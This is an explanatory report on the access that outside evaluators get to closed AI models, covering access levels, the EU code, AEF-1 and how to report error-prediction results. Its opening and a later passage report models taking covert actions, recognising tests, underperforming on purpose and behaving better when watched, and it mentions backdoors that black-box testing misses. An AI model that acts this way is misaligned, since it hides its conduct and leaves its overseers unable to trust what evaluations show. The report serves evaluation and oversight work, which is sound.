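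Some evaluators have had more than text-only access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, along with the classifiers' scores and known weaknesses. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the reasoning of the model o3 to remove passages in which it speculated that it was being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Standard text-only access does not allow this kind of editing.

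Outside evaluators have a precedent for getting access to log-probabilities but apparently none for activations. Charnock and colleagues cite an OpenAI source from 2023 as evidence that a company has let outsiders view log-probabilities. They knew of no closed model on which outside evaluators had tried white-box access. In May 2026, Apollo Research was still asking companies to provide activations by default whenever a model might be recognising tests or underperforming on purpose. Anthropic's staff can already use activations to check for test recognition. They found signs of it in Claude Mythos Preview's activations at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% in its written reasoning.

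### Three levels of evaluator access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes the one before it. The last column adds the methods for predicting correctness that each level would allow.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Methods it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, written reasoning, versions with fewer safety measures | System prompt, list of safety measures, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Stated confidence, agreement among answers, text classifiers |
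| AL2 | Log-probabilities, sampling controls, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Sampling settings, detailed description of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Token-probability scores, P(True), agreement at a chosen temperature |
| AL3 | All activations, gradients and logits | Full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Probes |

By this scale, the week that evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell short even of AL1.

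Like "grey-box", these labels can also be ambiguous. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three levels but puts raw reasoning at AL2 instead of AL1, and its AL2 also includes read access to selected activations. An evaluator who reports "AL2 access" might therefore have had some activations or none, so the report should list the actual inputs.

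### What the EU code requires

The European Commission published the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 (European Commission, 2025). Companies can follow the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, but they can also comply by other means (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The code's safety chapter concerns only providers of the most advanced models, which its drafters assumed meant about 5 to 15 companies (text reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*).

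Before release, a company that has signed the code must have independent outside evaluators test the model for systemic risks. The company is exempt if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or if it searched early and could not find qualified evaluators. The evaluators must get adequate access, including to activations, gradients, logits and reasoning "as appropriate". They must also get enough time, and the code describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without permission, which helps keep test questions secret.

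After release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its reasoning, and to a version with the fewest safety measures. This list doesn't include log-probabilities or activations. The company normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

The code does not specify when access to logits or activations is appropriate. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. It does not define "adequate". "Best practice" means the methods that providers accept as best, so the companies' own practices help set the standard that applies to them.

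Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods, and treat AL1 as the minimum under the code. The code could be read more strictly, because its opening principles say that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art. Under the same matching, that would be AL2, which includes log-probabilities. A company could reply that some of the evidence for calling AL2 the state of the art is outdated, since OpenAI and Google have removed log-probabilities from some newer models.

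None of this gives a clinic the right to better error predictions. The code covers systemic risks and specifies four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also lists unreliable performance and a tendency to hallucinate as traits that can contribute to systemic risk. An evaluator working on one of the four risks could therefore argue that predicting errors is part of the assessment, but the code does not specify whether it is.

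### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. It sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted in Charnock et al.). It also recommends telling evaluators the system prompt, known vulnerabilities and the results of earlier internal tests, where relevant.

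The standard places duties only on the evaluators who adopt it, so a company can still refuse access. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write the standard, says its public reports list the model configurations it could use and the dates of access. If the access was insufficient, SecureBio states this in the report and explains how it probably affected the conclusions. The developer sees the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable results.

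Whether an evaluator has sufficient access depends on the claim. Text-only access is enough to measure how well a model's stated confidence predicts its errors on a set of questions, but not to show that no other method would predict them better.

### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues made the main argument for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). As Hurel and colleagues summarise it, evaluators who can only send prompts can test a limited number of them, their choice of prompts biases the results, and they may misidentify what caused an answer. Charnock and colleagues add that such testing has been unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers. Casper also co-wrote Charnock's paper, so the two papers are not independent.

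This argument is weaker for correctness prediction. Someone looking for a backdoor may never think of the prompt that triggers it, but a clinic can test the model on a sample of the questions it receives. Evaluators who want activations to predict correctness therefore need evidence that activations improve the predictions. On open models, the improvement has ranged from almost nothing to large.

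Log-probabilities can partly make up for a short access period because they remove sampling noise. Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions with one token, and gives the right option a probability of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.5 on the other half. Its expected accuracy is 0.70. If an evaluator samples one answer to each of 400 questions, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.70 × 0.30/400), or 0.023. Averaging the probabilities instead leaves only the variation between questions, which has a variance of 0.04, so the standard error falls to √(0.04/400), or 0.010. Single samples would need 2,100 questions to reach the same precision. This advantage mostly disappears if the model reasons before it answers.

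Apollo Research argues that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Its evidence concerns deception and does not show that models answer factual questions differently in tests. Still, an evaluator can reduce the risk with little effort by using real customer questions in their original wording.

### Security and staffing objections

Companies worry that evaluators could leak or steal something valuable. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, list seven security risks, including model theft, accidental exposure and accounts that stay open after an evaluation ends. One of their examples is Meta's LLaMA, whose full weights appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent after Meta gave the model to approved researchers in 2023. Log-probabilities can also reveal parts of a model's design, and an evaluator who works for several companies could carry knowledge from one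 to another.

Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can use many white-box methods without receiving the weights. The company can keep the model on its own servers, return only selected values, log every action and close accounts automatically on an agreed date. The LLaMA leak is therefore weak evidence against this kind of access, since Meta had handed over the model itself. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware methods, some of which are not yet practical. Secure enclaves (isolated areas of a computer) still require all parties to be online at the same time, and other tools are too inefficient for large computations.

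The other objection is that safeguards and supervision take time from staff who may already be busy with a release. Longer evaluations can also delay the release, and if the model changes in the meantime, the evaluators will have tested a different version from the one customers get. Charnock and colleagues suggest following standard protocols, which shortens negotiations, and appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) proposes that national authorities accredit evaluators, which could save each company from vetting them separately.

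The delay is easier to avoid for correctness prediction, because the tests can wait until after the release, when the version is final and evaluators can use questions from real customers.

### What to request

The requests below start with those that help most methods and reveal least about the model.

1. **A fixed model version.** The evaluator asks for a dated version with the system prompt, tools and reasoning effort that people will use. It should stay available for repeat tests, and it reveals almost nothing new about the model.
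2. **Sampling controls and a high enough request limit.** These include the temperature and the number of answers per request. Collecting a main answer and five further answers to 600 questions takes 3,600 requests if the interface returns one answer at a time. Charnock and colleagues warn that low limits can prevent statistically significant results.
3. **Token log-probabilities.** The evaluator needs unrounded values for the visible answer and, for questions with fixed options, about five alternatives at the position of the choice. If the company refuses, the chosen token's value alone is still useful. This request matters less for a model that reasons first.
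4. **Scores computed inside the provider's systems.** The evaluator specifies a calculation, such as the average log-probability of the hidden reasoning or the output of a probe, and the company returns one number per answer.
5. **Supervised reading of activations.** The evaluator trains probes on the company's machines, with read-only access to a few layers.

Ordinary customers can often get the first two by choosing a dated version and suitable settings. The others may require an agreement with the company.

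The fourth request needs safeguards against mistakes and wishful results. If the score comes from a probe, the evaluator gives the company graded answers for training but withholds the grades for the test questions. The evaluator computes the AUROC only after the company returns its scores for those questions. It also helps if the company trains the same probe on randomly shuffled grades. That probe's AUROC should be close to 0.5, and a clearly higher figure suggests that information about the test answers has leaked into the training. A general assurance is much weaker evidence. OpenAI once confirmed to METR, another evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results, but such a statement doesn't let anyone calculate how well a predictor works.

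The request to read activations comes last because it exposes far more data. For 2,000 answers, recording one vector of 8,192 numbers from each of eight layers would produce 131 million numbers, compared with 2,000 for the fourth request. The evaluator can reduce the exposure by taking only the probe's scores off the company's machines. The request is also easier to justify if activations have clearly improved predictions on a similar open model.

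Apollo Research suggests that if a company's internal evaluators relied on some form of access, outside evaluators should get an equivalent unless the company can show that the outside evaluators don't need it. This rule could support any of these requests, so an evaluator can ask whether the company already uses an internal score to predict wrong answers. Whatever the reply, it is worth asking for any refusals in writing, because the report will need to explain them.

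### What to report

Under the EU code, companies must report to the Commission's AI Office what access outside evaluators had, but they may publish only a summary, so readers will often depend on the evaluators' own account. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends disclosing enough for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, for others to repeat it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) offers a more specific reporting standard, but it is for tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

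A report on correctness prediction should begin with the evaluators' access: the model version, the dates, the settings, the request limit and every kind of output the interface returned. It should then name the methods they could not use and explain why, since a refusal by the company shows that it withheld something, while a shortage of time or a decision not to ask does not.

Evaluators have to measure the predictor's performance on the model under test. The main figures to report are the number of graded answers, the share that were right, the AUROC with its interval, the calibration error, and the error rate among accepted answers with the coverage. Small samples need particular care because even if none of 60 accepted answers is wrong, the true error rate could still be almost 5%. At that rate, all 60 would be right about 5% of the time.

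Missing access also limits what the report can claim:

| What was missing | A claim the results can support | A claim they cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 on these questions | Log-probabilities would not have helped |
| Activations | The text-only predictor missed these errors | The model had no internal sign of these errors |
| Temperature control | The answers agreed at the provider's setting | The answers would agree at any setting |
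| A fixed version | The threshold worked on answers from these dates | The threshold works on the current model |

If the evaluators used an open model to estimate how much missing access worsened their predictions, they should name that model and not present the figure as the loss on the closed model.

A statement for an invented model could read as follows:

> The evaluators tested the October 1, 2026 version of Model X at medium reasoning effort. Between October 5 and 16, they graded its answers to 600 questions from patients at one clinic. They had text-only access with a summary of the model's reasoning. The provider fixed the temperature and refused a request for log-probabilities, and the evaluators did not request activations. Without either, they could not test token-probability scores or probes. Their predictor averages the model's stated confidence with the agreement among five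 further answers. They calibrated it and chose a threshold on 300 answers, then tested it on the other 300, of which 240 were right. The AUROC was 0.78 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.84), 0.05 higher than for stated confidence alone (0.01 to 0.09), and the calibration error was 0.04. The predictor accepted 150 answers, of which 11 were wrong (7%, interval 4% to 13%). These results do not show whether log-probabilities or activations would have predicted the errors better, and they may not hold for other clinics, other settings or later versions of Model X.
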